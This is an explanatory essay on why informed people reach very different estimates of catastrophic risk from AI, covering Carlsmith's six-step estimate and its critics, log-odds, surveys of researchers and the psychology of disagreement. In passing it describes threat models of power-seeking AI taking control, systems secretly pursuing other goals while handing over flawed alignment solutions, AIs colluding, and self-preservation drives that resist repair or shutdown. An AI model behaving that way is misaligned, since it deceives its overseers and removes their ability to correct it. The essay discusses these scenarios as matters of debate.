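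Several of the sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. The record on capabilities weakens that argument, because a decade of progress arrived in three or four years. If all the dangers they expected between 2100 and 2200 arrived in this century instead, their own medians imply that their estimate of a severe outcome before 2100 would rise from about 8% to about 20%. Faster progress would not affect their other arguments, that advanced AI may have no motive to kill everyone and that doing so would be extremely difficult.

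## Why informed people reach such different estimates

The two sides in the 2023 experiment could list each other's best arguments, yet their median estimates still ended at 0.12% and 20%. Much of the gap arises because people combine uncertain steps in different ways and start from different assumptions about how new technologies usually turn out. They also picture advanced AI differently, some as a tool and others as something with aims of its own. Some well-informed people refuse to give a number because they doubt that it would mean anything.

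### Multiplying the steps

Someone who thinks that several things must go wrong before a catastrophe can estimate each one and multiply. The best-known example comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a probability to each of six steps by 2070, assuming each time that all the earlier steps had happened:

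1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
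4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%.

Moderate changes to the probability of each step have a large effect on the result. If a more worried reader halves the doubt at every step, so that 40% becomes 70% and 80% becomes 90%, the product rises to about 29%. If a more sceptical reader cuts every figure by 40%, so that 40% becomes 24%, it falls to about 0.24%. The two readers' totals differ by a factor of about 120, although their figures for each step differ by less than a factor of three. In the earlier worked example, the worried reader should support a shutdown and Carlsmith a pause, while the sceptical reader should reject even safety tests.

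Carlsmith asked readers to treat the figures as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people fail to imagine how different the world must be if the early steps have already happened, and forget that the outcome might come about without some of the steps. He also thinks they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. One of his examples was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death will live again. Kaufman quotes the objection and answers it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

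Overlooking a shared cause of failure can make an estimate far too low, as an invented example shows. Suppose the world's institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are competent, each of six safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, and if they are incompetent, each has a 90% chance. Each safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%. But the true chance that all six fail is 27%, because incompetent institutions would make every safeguard likely to fail. One failure would also be evidence of incompetence, which would raise the chance that the next safeguard fails from 50% to 82%.

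Nate Soares also objects in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe, when one could equally list what has to go right for humanity to survive. In Soares's example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Middling figures can therefore produce a low or a high risk estimate, depending on which outcome one breaks into steps. Soares's own figures for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

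These objections concern how people use the method. The multiplication itself is valid if each figure takes the earlier steps into account. Kaufman points out that companies routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Carlsmith replied to Soares that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, and that some predictions do require many things to happen. For example, multiplying is a reasonable way to estimate the chance that a person wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning. Carlsmith also compressed his argument into three steps and again got about 5%, but he had chosen the figures to be consistent with the longer version, so this is not an independent check.

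Listing many routes to catastrophe can cause the opposite error. Someone who gives each of ten routes a 10% chance may feel that disaster is practically certain, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 65%.

Reviews of Carlsmith's argument help show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosopher David Thorstad and a group of superforecasters, whose median forecasts here date from May 2023.

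| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
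| Product of the steps | 5% | 44% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| Total the reviewer gave | 5% | 65% | 1% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and the superforecasters both gave a higher total than their steps imply, as one would expect if Yudkowsky's objection is right. The superforecasters' case is weaker evidence, because a group's median total need not equal the product of its median steps. But Kokotajlo's total is only 1.5 times what his steps imply, and the superforecasters' is 5 times, while the two totals are a factor of 65 apart, so the method can't account for most of the gap between them.

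They also disagree little about whether people will build such systems or whether safe ones will be much harder to build. Most of the gap comes from steps 4 and 5. Kokotajlo thinks misaligned systems would very probably do enormous damage and then take over, while the superforecasters think people would probably prevent or contain the damage. Thorstad disagrees at an earlier point, because he was not persuaded that advanced systems would tend to seek power.

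In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain would get almost the same result from his original figures, because the other four multiply to 9.9%. That certainty is still debatable. In a later online exchange, one participant offered to bet that the incentives in the second step already existed, since companies were plainly trying to build such systems. Another put that step at 90–95%, because Carlsmith's definition is narrower than "AI agents" and a different kind of system might be more useful.

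### Where people start

Two people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about the risk, because they held different views before they saw it. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their starting odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose Ann starts at 0.1% because no invention has ever wiped out humanity, and Ben starts at 50% because nobody has ever built anything smarter than people. Both then learn something they agree is ten times more likely if AI will wipe out humanity than if it won't. Ann's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, while Ben's rise from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91%.

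Ben has moved much further in percentage points, but both have moved the same distance in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and on that scale they are as far apart as they were at the start. Ann would need evidence of about 1,000 to 1 to reach 50%. Moving from one final median in the 2023 experiment to the other would take evidence of about 200 to 1, and any argument about a technology that does not exist yet is unlikely to be that strong.

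A person's initial estimate depends largely on which past cases they consider comparable. Optimists often compare AI with earlier inventions, which mostly worked as their makers intended. Pessimists point out that the makers of those inventions rarely foresaw the long-term effects. Social media companies, for example, made few early efforts to find out how their products might harm society.

Other people compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Humans now decide the fate of chimpanzees, and the reason seems to be intelligence, not strength. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. They also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. Some of Carlsmith's other cases favour optimism. Countries such as the United States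 cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

None of these comparisons is obviously the right one, since each fits AI in some respects. Choosing among them takes judgement, and more data about AI systems will not settle the choice quickly. Blaming different starting assumptions can also become an excuse. A participant in one online discussion of the subject complained that people like to do this because it spares them from having to examine why others disagree.

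Disagreement about where to start often becomes disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. People who want strong evidence before taking extinction seriously tend to regard a low estimate as the cautious one. Yudkowsky argued against this in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge, for which a cautious accountant assumes half as many paying drivers as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many drivers as expected, most of them in heavy trucks. A reader of Carlsmith's draft similarly observed that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like a lot of confidence. Carlsmith took the worry seriously but did not consider it a strong argument by itself, because one still has to look at the evidence for the disaster.

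The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne place the burden of proof on optimists by examining "survival stories", accounts of how humanity might avoid destruction by AI. In one of them, AI systems become extremely powerful but people align them with human values. They challenge this story by arguing that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, that such systems would have reasons to seek power and protect themselves, and that alignment techniques have a poor record so far.

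This approach makes optimists explain what they expect to go right, but it also has a bias. One successful story is enough for survival, so a longer list of stories lowers the estimated risk, just as a longer list of steps does. With four independent stories, the risk is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of failing and 41% if each has an 80% chance.

The engineer's caution belongs in the choice of a plan, not in the probability estimate. The formula for the decision threshold already gives extinction far more weight than wasted money because the loss is so much larger. Raising the probability to be on the safe side therefore counts the same danger twice, while lowering it to avoid sounding alarmist biases the estimate in the other direction.

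### A tool or an agent

People also disagree about what advanced AI will be like. Some expect it to be like other software, with faults that engineers can find and repair, while others think it could pursue goals of its own, in which case it may try to prevent those repairs.

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander puts the risk at about 33%. He expects several generations of AI between today's systems and one that could kill everyone, and his estimate depends partly on how these intermediate systems behave. On the optimistic view, millions of systems as capable as great scientists will help people solve alignment before the deadly one arrives. On the pessimistic view, some of them will secretly have other goals and will behave perfectly while handing over solutions that look convincing but do not work.

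The right view depends partly on how consistently such systems pursue a single goal. In March 2023, Alexander thought that language models were mostly bundles of habits without coherent aims, and that coherence would probably increase gradually. The estimate also depends on how easily AI systems could conspire with each other, how hard it is to check a proposed solution, how easy it is to invent a weapon that kills everyone, whether abilities will increase suddenly, and how people would react to catching the first few treacherous systems. News of an AI that is very good at research may therefore reassure an optimist and alarm a pessimist.

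*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether these pictures divide people who work on AI. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from objections that researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

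| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
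| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Some answers tended to go together. People who expected AIs to remain tools were also more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated, and they tended to want AGI sooner. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned. Field concludes that there are two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

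The two are less separate than this suggests. Since 77% of participants thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Safety researchers also differed little from everyone else on the central claim of the "agent" view, that AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. They differed far more on whether people could turn a misbehaving system off. In the reviews of Carlsmith's argument, the largest gap between Kokotajlo and the superforecasters was also about whether people could stay in control.

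Field's other main conclusion is that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Participants rated their familiarity with four safety concepts. A third said they had at most heard of the alignment problem. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

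The abstract exaggerates this result. It says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. According to the paper's table, 37% knew at least a little about it, and still others had heard the term.

People who knew AI safety concepts were somewhat less sceptical of the risks. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and considering the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with that concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

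Even this weak relationship may be due in large part to a few people. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Most came through one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. They presumably knew the concepts well and, on average, firmly rejected the idea of an off switch. They could easily make up a quarter of the people familiar with scalable oversight.

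The correlation also doesn't show that reading about alignment makes people worried, since worried people are more likely to read about it, and people who consider the whole subject misguided have little reason to learn its vocabulary. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, although most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

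Field tried to test directly how reading affects concern by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 87 people left at that stage, divided among the four texts, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

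Unfamiliarity with the arguments can explain only part of the disagreement. It may well be one reason for low concern among ordinary researchers, and newcomers at the Harvard event became more worried after hearing the arguments. But the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument still put the risk at 1%, and the sceptics in the 2023 experiment hardly changed their estimates after weeks of study.

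### Do the numbers mean anything?

All of this assumes that people have a probability to report, but many AI researchers may not. In an online discussion of the 2022 Expert Survey, one commenter suggested that these researchers will write down a figure when surveyed, but that it does not correspond to anything they believe. In this view, they doubt that abstract arguments about future systems provide any evidence at all, so they do not count extinction among the possible outcomes in their everyday thinking. If that is right, some survey answers are better understood as polite responses to a question the respondents would never have asked than as low or high estimates.

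The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, no matter who makes them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes their view that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

The reasoning is that a trustworthy probability must be based on data or tested theory. The risk of dying in a plane crash is based on a century of accident records, and a weather forecast is based on physics as well as past weather. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a tested theory of when it would. That leaves personal judgement, and Shendruk calls the result "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view, averaging many baseless estimates only produces another baseless estimate. Expertise in AI does not help either,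 since Grace's team itself warned that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly.

Part of this argument is well supported. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, and answers about extinction depend heavily on the format of the question. No policy should depend on whether the risk is 5% or 6%. But the argument applies equally to very low estimates, so anyone who accepts it can claim neither that the risk is negligible nor that it is 10%.

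The usual reply is that people still have to decide what to do, even if they refuse to give a number. Carlsmith observes that people who care about the future and try to influence it are often betting on it, even without an explicit forecast. With the costs in the worked example, a government that declines even safety tests is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, and one that chooses a pause is acting as if it were between about 2.7% and 15%. Carlsmith also thinks that a rough figure is more informative than a phrase such as "significant risk", and makes it easier for others to say where they disagree.

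The reply is right that nobody can avoid the choice, but a choice does not always reveal a probability estimate. A government might reject a pause because it expects rivals to ignore one, not because it considers the danger small. Critics of the numbers can also look for measures that make sense across a very wide range of estimates, such as the safety tests in the worked example. This works well for precautions that require little sacrifice, but it helps little with those that require a lot, which are what people mainly argue about.

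Officials can also choose a drastic plan without settling on a single probability. Suppose they say only that the risk is between 0.24% and 29%, the two results from adjusting Carlsmith's steps. They could pick the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most that it could fall short of whichever plan would have been best. If the risk is 29%, a pause falls short of a shutdown by 0.042, on a scale where 1 is everything at stake. If it is 0.24%, a pause falls short of doing nothing by about 0.005. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.042 for a pause, 0.049 for a shutdown, 0.089 for safety tests and 0.095 for doing nothing, so by this rule they would choose the pause.

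The officials still had to decide where the range ends. If they had set the upper limit at 50%, the worst-case regret for a pause would have been 0.105, and they would have chosen a shutdown under the same rule. Officials who exclude 50% because it seems absurd are also making an estimate, and they need reasons for it.

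## How people judge those who hold a different estimate

In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a writer who put the chance of doom at 70% said that people who put it below about 20% were being very unreasonable. A reader replied that 70% and 20% are quite close in log-odds. The writer agreed that log-odds were the right scale but still found an estimate of 10–20% baffling. The writer thought AI would go badly by default, with a few unlikely ways for it to go well, and that someone at 10–20% seemed to believe the reverse. The writer could understand such an estimate only from someone who did not know how soon superintelligence might arrive or had not thought much about alignment.

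### The distance between two estimates

The reader's claim is easy to check, here with natural logarithms.

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7:3 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 1:4 | −1.39 |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −6.91 |

Estimates of 70% and 20% are 2.2 apart in natural log-odds, while estimates of 20% and 0.1% are 5.5 apart. In percentage points, the first gap is larger, at 50 compared with about 20.

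Distance on the log-odds scale measures how much evidence separates two people's estimates. Moving from 20% to 70% takes evidence of about 9 to 1, while moving from 0.1% to 20% takes about 250 to 1. The reader argued that when the distance is small, it is easy to imagine a reasonable person holding the other estimate, who may have come across a little evidence elsewhere. The writer had recently moved from 85% to 70%, partly because Hinton and Bengio had voiced concern and the public had reacted better than the writer expected. That was a change of 0.9 in log-odds, and two or three more changes of that size would bring the writer to 20%.

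A small distance between two people's estimates weakens the case for calling only one of the estimates unreasonable. It does not make either one reasonable, because both can be badly wrong.

Another participant rightly objected that log-odds violate common sense, because 20% and 70% call for such different actions. The expected loss depends on the probability itself, so a precaution that removes half of the risk prevents a loss of 0.35 at 70% and only 0.1 at 20%. In the earlier worked example, both people would favour a shutdown, but if they thought a shutdown would cause twice as much loss, the person at 20% would want a pause instead. People at 0.1% and 0.001% are further apart in log-odds, by 4.6, yet they would agree that even safety tests are not worth doing. People who quarrel bitterly over plans may therefore be separated by less evidence than people who get along well.

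The LessWrong discussion became more productive when someone who put the risk at 20–30% explained how they had reached that estimate. They also expected doom if people made only small efforts to prevent it, but thought the actual efforts would be substantial. They listed several developments that might help, such as AI making it easier for people to coordinate, and gave rough probabilities for most of them, including 20% for enough coordination to hold off the most dangerous systems. By then the two were disagreeing about how governments and companies would behave, which is much easier to discuss than whether one of them is being unreasonable.

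### Naive realism and the bias blind spot

The writer first explained a low estimate by supposing that the other person lacked information. In the 1990s, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described this habit as part of naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are. Someone who believes this expects any informed and reasonable person to agree, and so concludes that anyone who disagrees is uninformed, irrational or biased.

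The most charitable of these explanations is that the other person lacks information, and people can test it by sharing what they know. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why do people view the world so differently?* (2016), Ross and Ward concluded that naive realism makes people confident in what rational, open-minded discussion can achieve. When discussion fails, only the less charitable explanations are left. Weeks of debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters barely changed either group's views, so people who argue about AI risk are likely to be left with those explanations often.

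Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, tested how accurately opponents see each other. In one of their two studies, 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral Stanford students read about a Black man who died in New York in 1986 when a car hit him as he fled white pursuers. The students rated how much they believed statements about the case, some of which reflected badly on the pursuers and some on the victim. They also predicted how the liberals and the conservatives would answer.

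On a scale from 0 (most hostile to the victim) to 100 (most hostile to the pursuers), liberals averaged 63 and conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points. Liberals and conservatives both assumed a gap of about 36 points, and neutrals assumed 41. Every conservative was less hostile to the victim than all three groups expected the average conservative to be. Psychologists call this exaggeration false polarization. Neutral students exaggerated the gap too, which suggests that the exaggeration does not come from taking a side.

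Participants also said that political ideology had influenced other people, on their own side as well as the opposing one, more than it had influenced them. The researchers' other study, of students for and against abortion rights, gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. For instance, the two sides differed slightly more than they had assumed about whether restricting abortion would lead to more adoptions and wider use of birth control. Both studies were small, and some students may have pictured a typical extremist when asked to estimate an average.

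The tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself is called the bias blind spot, after *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002). The researchers described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, including taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Students at an elite university might have some reason to think they are less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap narrowed to 5.05 against 5.85 and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination or stage fright, which are hard to miss in oneself.

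Later research found the same tendency in other groups. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, only one of 661 adults said they were more biased than average. Professional training does not seem to remove the tendency. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* reports that forensic experts see much less bias in their own judgements than in those of other forensic experts, and that the cause is still unclear.

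Another of Ross's experiments most closely resembles the step from judging an estimate wrong to judging its holder unreasonable. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?* reports that students read questionnaires their peers had filled in. They thought peers who agreed with them had reached their opinions by reasoning, and attributed the opinions of those who disagreed to error. Unlike the participants in the 1995 studies, these students excused people on their own side, so the findings are less consistent about how people see their allies than about how they see themselves.

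None of these experiments was about AI, but it is plausible to infer that people with high and low risk estimates see each other in the same way. There is less direct evidence about AI, and it does not fit the pattern neatly. In the 2023 experiment, each side could list the other's main arguments. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried other participants were. They thought the others' views were closer to their own than they were, which is a different mistake from false polarization.

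The gap between the two camps' estimates is real, whereas most of the gap that Robinson's students perceived was imaginary. If the two camps do exaggerate their differences, they probably do so more about policy than about probability. A concerned participant who learned only that a sceptic had put the risk at 1% might assume that the sceptic wanted to do nothing, but many sceptics in the 2023 experiment wanted something done.

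### What researchers think their colleagues believe

People often judge whether an opinion is eccentric by estimating how many informed people share it, and they can easily get this wrong. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. They analysed answers from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that criterion. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then predicted what share of researchers meeting the criterion would agree, using five ranges such as 20–40%.

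| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Ethical concerns can conflict with scientific progress | 59% | 74% |
| Language models trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

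Respondents made their largest error about scaling. They thought nearly half of their colleagues believed in it, when only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most researchers thought. Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The few who called themselves completely confident were wrong by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those only slightly confident.

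Respondents did better on artificial general intelligence. They correctly expected the field to be divided over whether it should be a priority, and 58% agreed that it should. This may be partly luck, a possibility Michael and colleagues also raise. All the predictions in the table are between 47% and 65%, and guesses near the middle are much more accurate for evenly divided questions than for lopsided ones. Respondents predicted the total share who agreed, not what each camp believed, so the survey does not test false polarization.

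One of the survey's organisers summarised the results for LessWrong in *Survey of NLP Researchers*. A reader there said they had expected fewer of these researchers to take general AI seriously or to consider it potentially catastrophic.

People who work on AI risk have also misjudged each other's estimates. In 2017, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a more than 10% chance that failure to solve technical safety problems would cause a permanent and drastic loss of value. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, put a similar question to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Of the 19 respondents from the organisations in the prediction, 11 (58%) gave more than 10%. Bensinger thought that opinion had partly shifted since 2017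 but that the result also cast doubt on his original claim. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the results, by contrast, had predicted much lower answers than people gave.

Bensinger's respondents also disagreed widely with each other. Their answers to that question ranged from about 2% to 98%, a gap of 7.8 in log-odds, which is larger than the gap between 20% and 0.1%. The phrase "what safety researchers think" therefore covers views that are further apart than those of a typical worried person and a typical sceptic.

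In 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported a larger survey of about 125 alignment researchers, most of them recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The researchers gave their own opinions and then predicted those of the alignment community. They generally did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, perhaps because people discuss their work more often than their forecasts.

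In a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, respondents overestimated how promising others found work on AI risk, with an average prediction of 4.43 out of 5 against an average answer of 3.84. In a comment on the Forum's copy, a critic with data from much larger samples argued that highly engaged members do put long-term causes first, while less engaged members favour causes such as global poverty. If so, respondents may have been picturing the members they heard from most. A newcomer who makes this mistake could think their own moderate estimate is unusual and keep quiet about it, even though much of the community shares it.

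### Should a dissenting equal change your mind?

Suppose you put the risk at 20% and someone as well informed and intelligent as you puts it at 0.1%. Philosophers call such a person your epistemic peer and disagree about how you should respond to the difference.

David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out what everyone at the table owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks that each should become much less confident, and should consider the other's answer about as likely to be right as their own. The argument can be set out in steps:

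1. Before comparing answers, you have good reason to think the other person as likely as you to get the question right.
2. You learn that the two of you disagree.
3. To conclude that the other person made the mistake, you need a reason that does not depend on the reasoning in dispute. "I got $43, so $45 must be wrong" does not count.
4. You have no such reason.
5. You should therefore think the other person as likely to be right as you are, and move towards them.

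Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view. Thomas Kelly rejects the third step. He argues that the original evidence still matters after people discover that they disagree, and that someone who judged it well may have good reason to revise their view less than someone who judged it badly.

One of Kelly's arguments can be illustrated with AI risk. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 1%, but two careless people arrive at 20% and 30%. If reasonableness only requires them to split the difference, they can settle on 25% and count as perfectly reasonable, although neither has weighed the evidence properly. This is a good objection to treating agreement as a substitute for evidence. But Kelly's view is hard to apply, because a person who has judged the evidence badly usually feels as sure as one who has judged it well, so both will believe they are the one who may keep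 their estimate.

In the restaurant example, the friends can also check an answer against the total bill. If one friend said that everyone owed $450, more than the whole bill, the other could dismiss the answer without redoing the arithmetic. The LessWrong writer reacted to an estimate of 10–20% somewhat as if it were $450, although nobody has a comparable total for checking estimates of AI risk.

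Elga accepts that his view requires little in many real disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so neither had good reason to consider the other a peer on the subject, and the first step of the argument fails. The same is often true of disputes about AI. The two sides in the 2023 experiment differed in how they reasoned about the future in general, so each could say that the other was unreliable on the subject. But a dozen disagreements may all follow from one difference in outlook, and counting them as a dozen separate reasons to distrust someone makes that person look less reliable than they are.

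People who agree to meet halfway still have to decide how to calculate the midpoint. The final medians in the 2023 experiment were 20% and 0.12%, which average about 10% but have a log-odds midpoint of 1.7%. With the costs in the worked example, a 10% risk would justify a pause, while a 1.7% risk would justify only safety tests. The choice of method makes little difference for estimates of 70% and 20%, which average 45% and have a log-odds midpoint of 43%.

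Some philosophers think that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable estimate. If they are right, two people who start from different but defensible assumptions could each accept that the other is reasonable and still keep their own estimate. They could also call each other's estimates wrong without criticizing the reasoning behind them.

### Who counts as an equal?

The first step of the argument depends on knowing how reliable the other person is. Many specialists, who seem the obvious people to trust, chose their field because they were already worried. An invented example shows how much this can skew opinion among specialists. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments. If the arguments are strong, 300 become worried, and if they are weak, 100 do. In either case, half of the worried people go to work on AI safety, along with one in a hundred of the rest.

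| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, among everyone who studied the arguments | 30% | 10% |
| Specialists who are worried | 150 | 50 |
| Specialists who are not worried | 7 | 9 |
| Worried, among specialists | 96% | 85% |

Most specialists would be worried whether the arguments were strong or weak, so their near-agreement is weak evidence that the arguments are strong. The share of worried people among everyone who studied the arguments would be much better evidence, but nobody keeps a list of those who read them, were unconvinced and went back to other work.

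In January 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied this idea to the arguments themselves in an essay he called a "highly personal skepticism braindump". He considered the risk important but distrusted very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He argued that a small, clever community had spent years finding and spreading arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group had worked as hard on the other side. The case for danger may therefore look better developed to a newcomer because more effort has gone into it. Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts and worried about social pressures within the community.

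The February 2026 poll of existential-risk leaders, whose median estimate was 25%, led to a dispute over who had been invited. One critic complained that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared a particular cluster of ideas, which the critic thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, the critic said, and presented the guests' answers as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that guests' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many guests had probably answered before reading them. The critic was mainly objecting to the results about priorities, but the choice of guests affects the risk estimates just as much. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms and do not expect general AI soon tend to call themselves AI ethicists,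 and would be unlikely to attend such an event.

There are good replies to the more general charge. Pressure to conform cannot be overwhelming in a field whose members gave Bensinger answers from 2% to 98%, although he warned that some respondents might have been influenced by knowing that he considered the risk high. Selection explains why worried people are common among specialists, but it does not show whether their arguments are sound, because an argument that someone found by looking for it can still be correct. Sempere's point is a reason to search harder for counterarguments and to give less weight to the number of specialists who are worried.

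Sceptics may have their own motives for judging the risk to be low. A researcher whose salary, shares or reputation depend on AI could lose out if it proved too dangerous to build. Safety researchers might lose their funding if it turned out to be harmless. In the 2023 Expert Survey, researchers in industry and academia had the same median estimate, which suggests that working for a company does not by itself make people much less worried. The survey did not compare people who owned shares in AI companies with people who did not, so the effect could be stronger among those with most at stake.

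A personal stake is a legitimate reason to trust someone's judgement less because it is independent of the reasoning in dispute, as the third step of Christensen's argument requires. To be consistent, people would have to apply the same discount to themselves, but research on the bias blind spot suggests they seldom do. An executive has a financial incentive to be optimistic and a safety researcher has one to worry, and each will easily notice the other's incentive.

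One way around the problem is to look at people who did not choose their work because of the danger and have little to gain from either answer. This does not settle the matter, because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a far lower median estimate than ordinary AI researchers do. Some of the difference arises because the researchers' estimates also cover disempowerment. The researchers do have a stake in the answer through their careers in AI, but this would more naturally lower their estimates than raise them.

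## How labels such as "moderate", "radical" and "doomer" work

When people call someone in the AI debate extreme, they may mean that the person's estimate of extinction risk is very high or very low, that their plan would require large sacrifices, that their methods are confrontational, or that their view is far from the audience's own. A person can be extreme in one of these respects and ordinary in the others. Listeners often miss this and misjudge what the person believes or wants.

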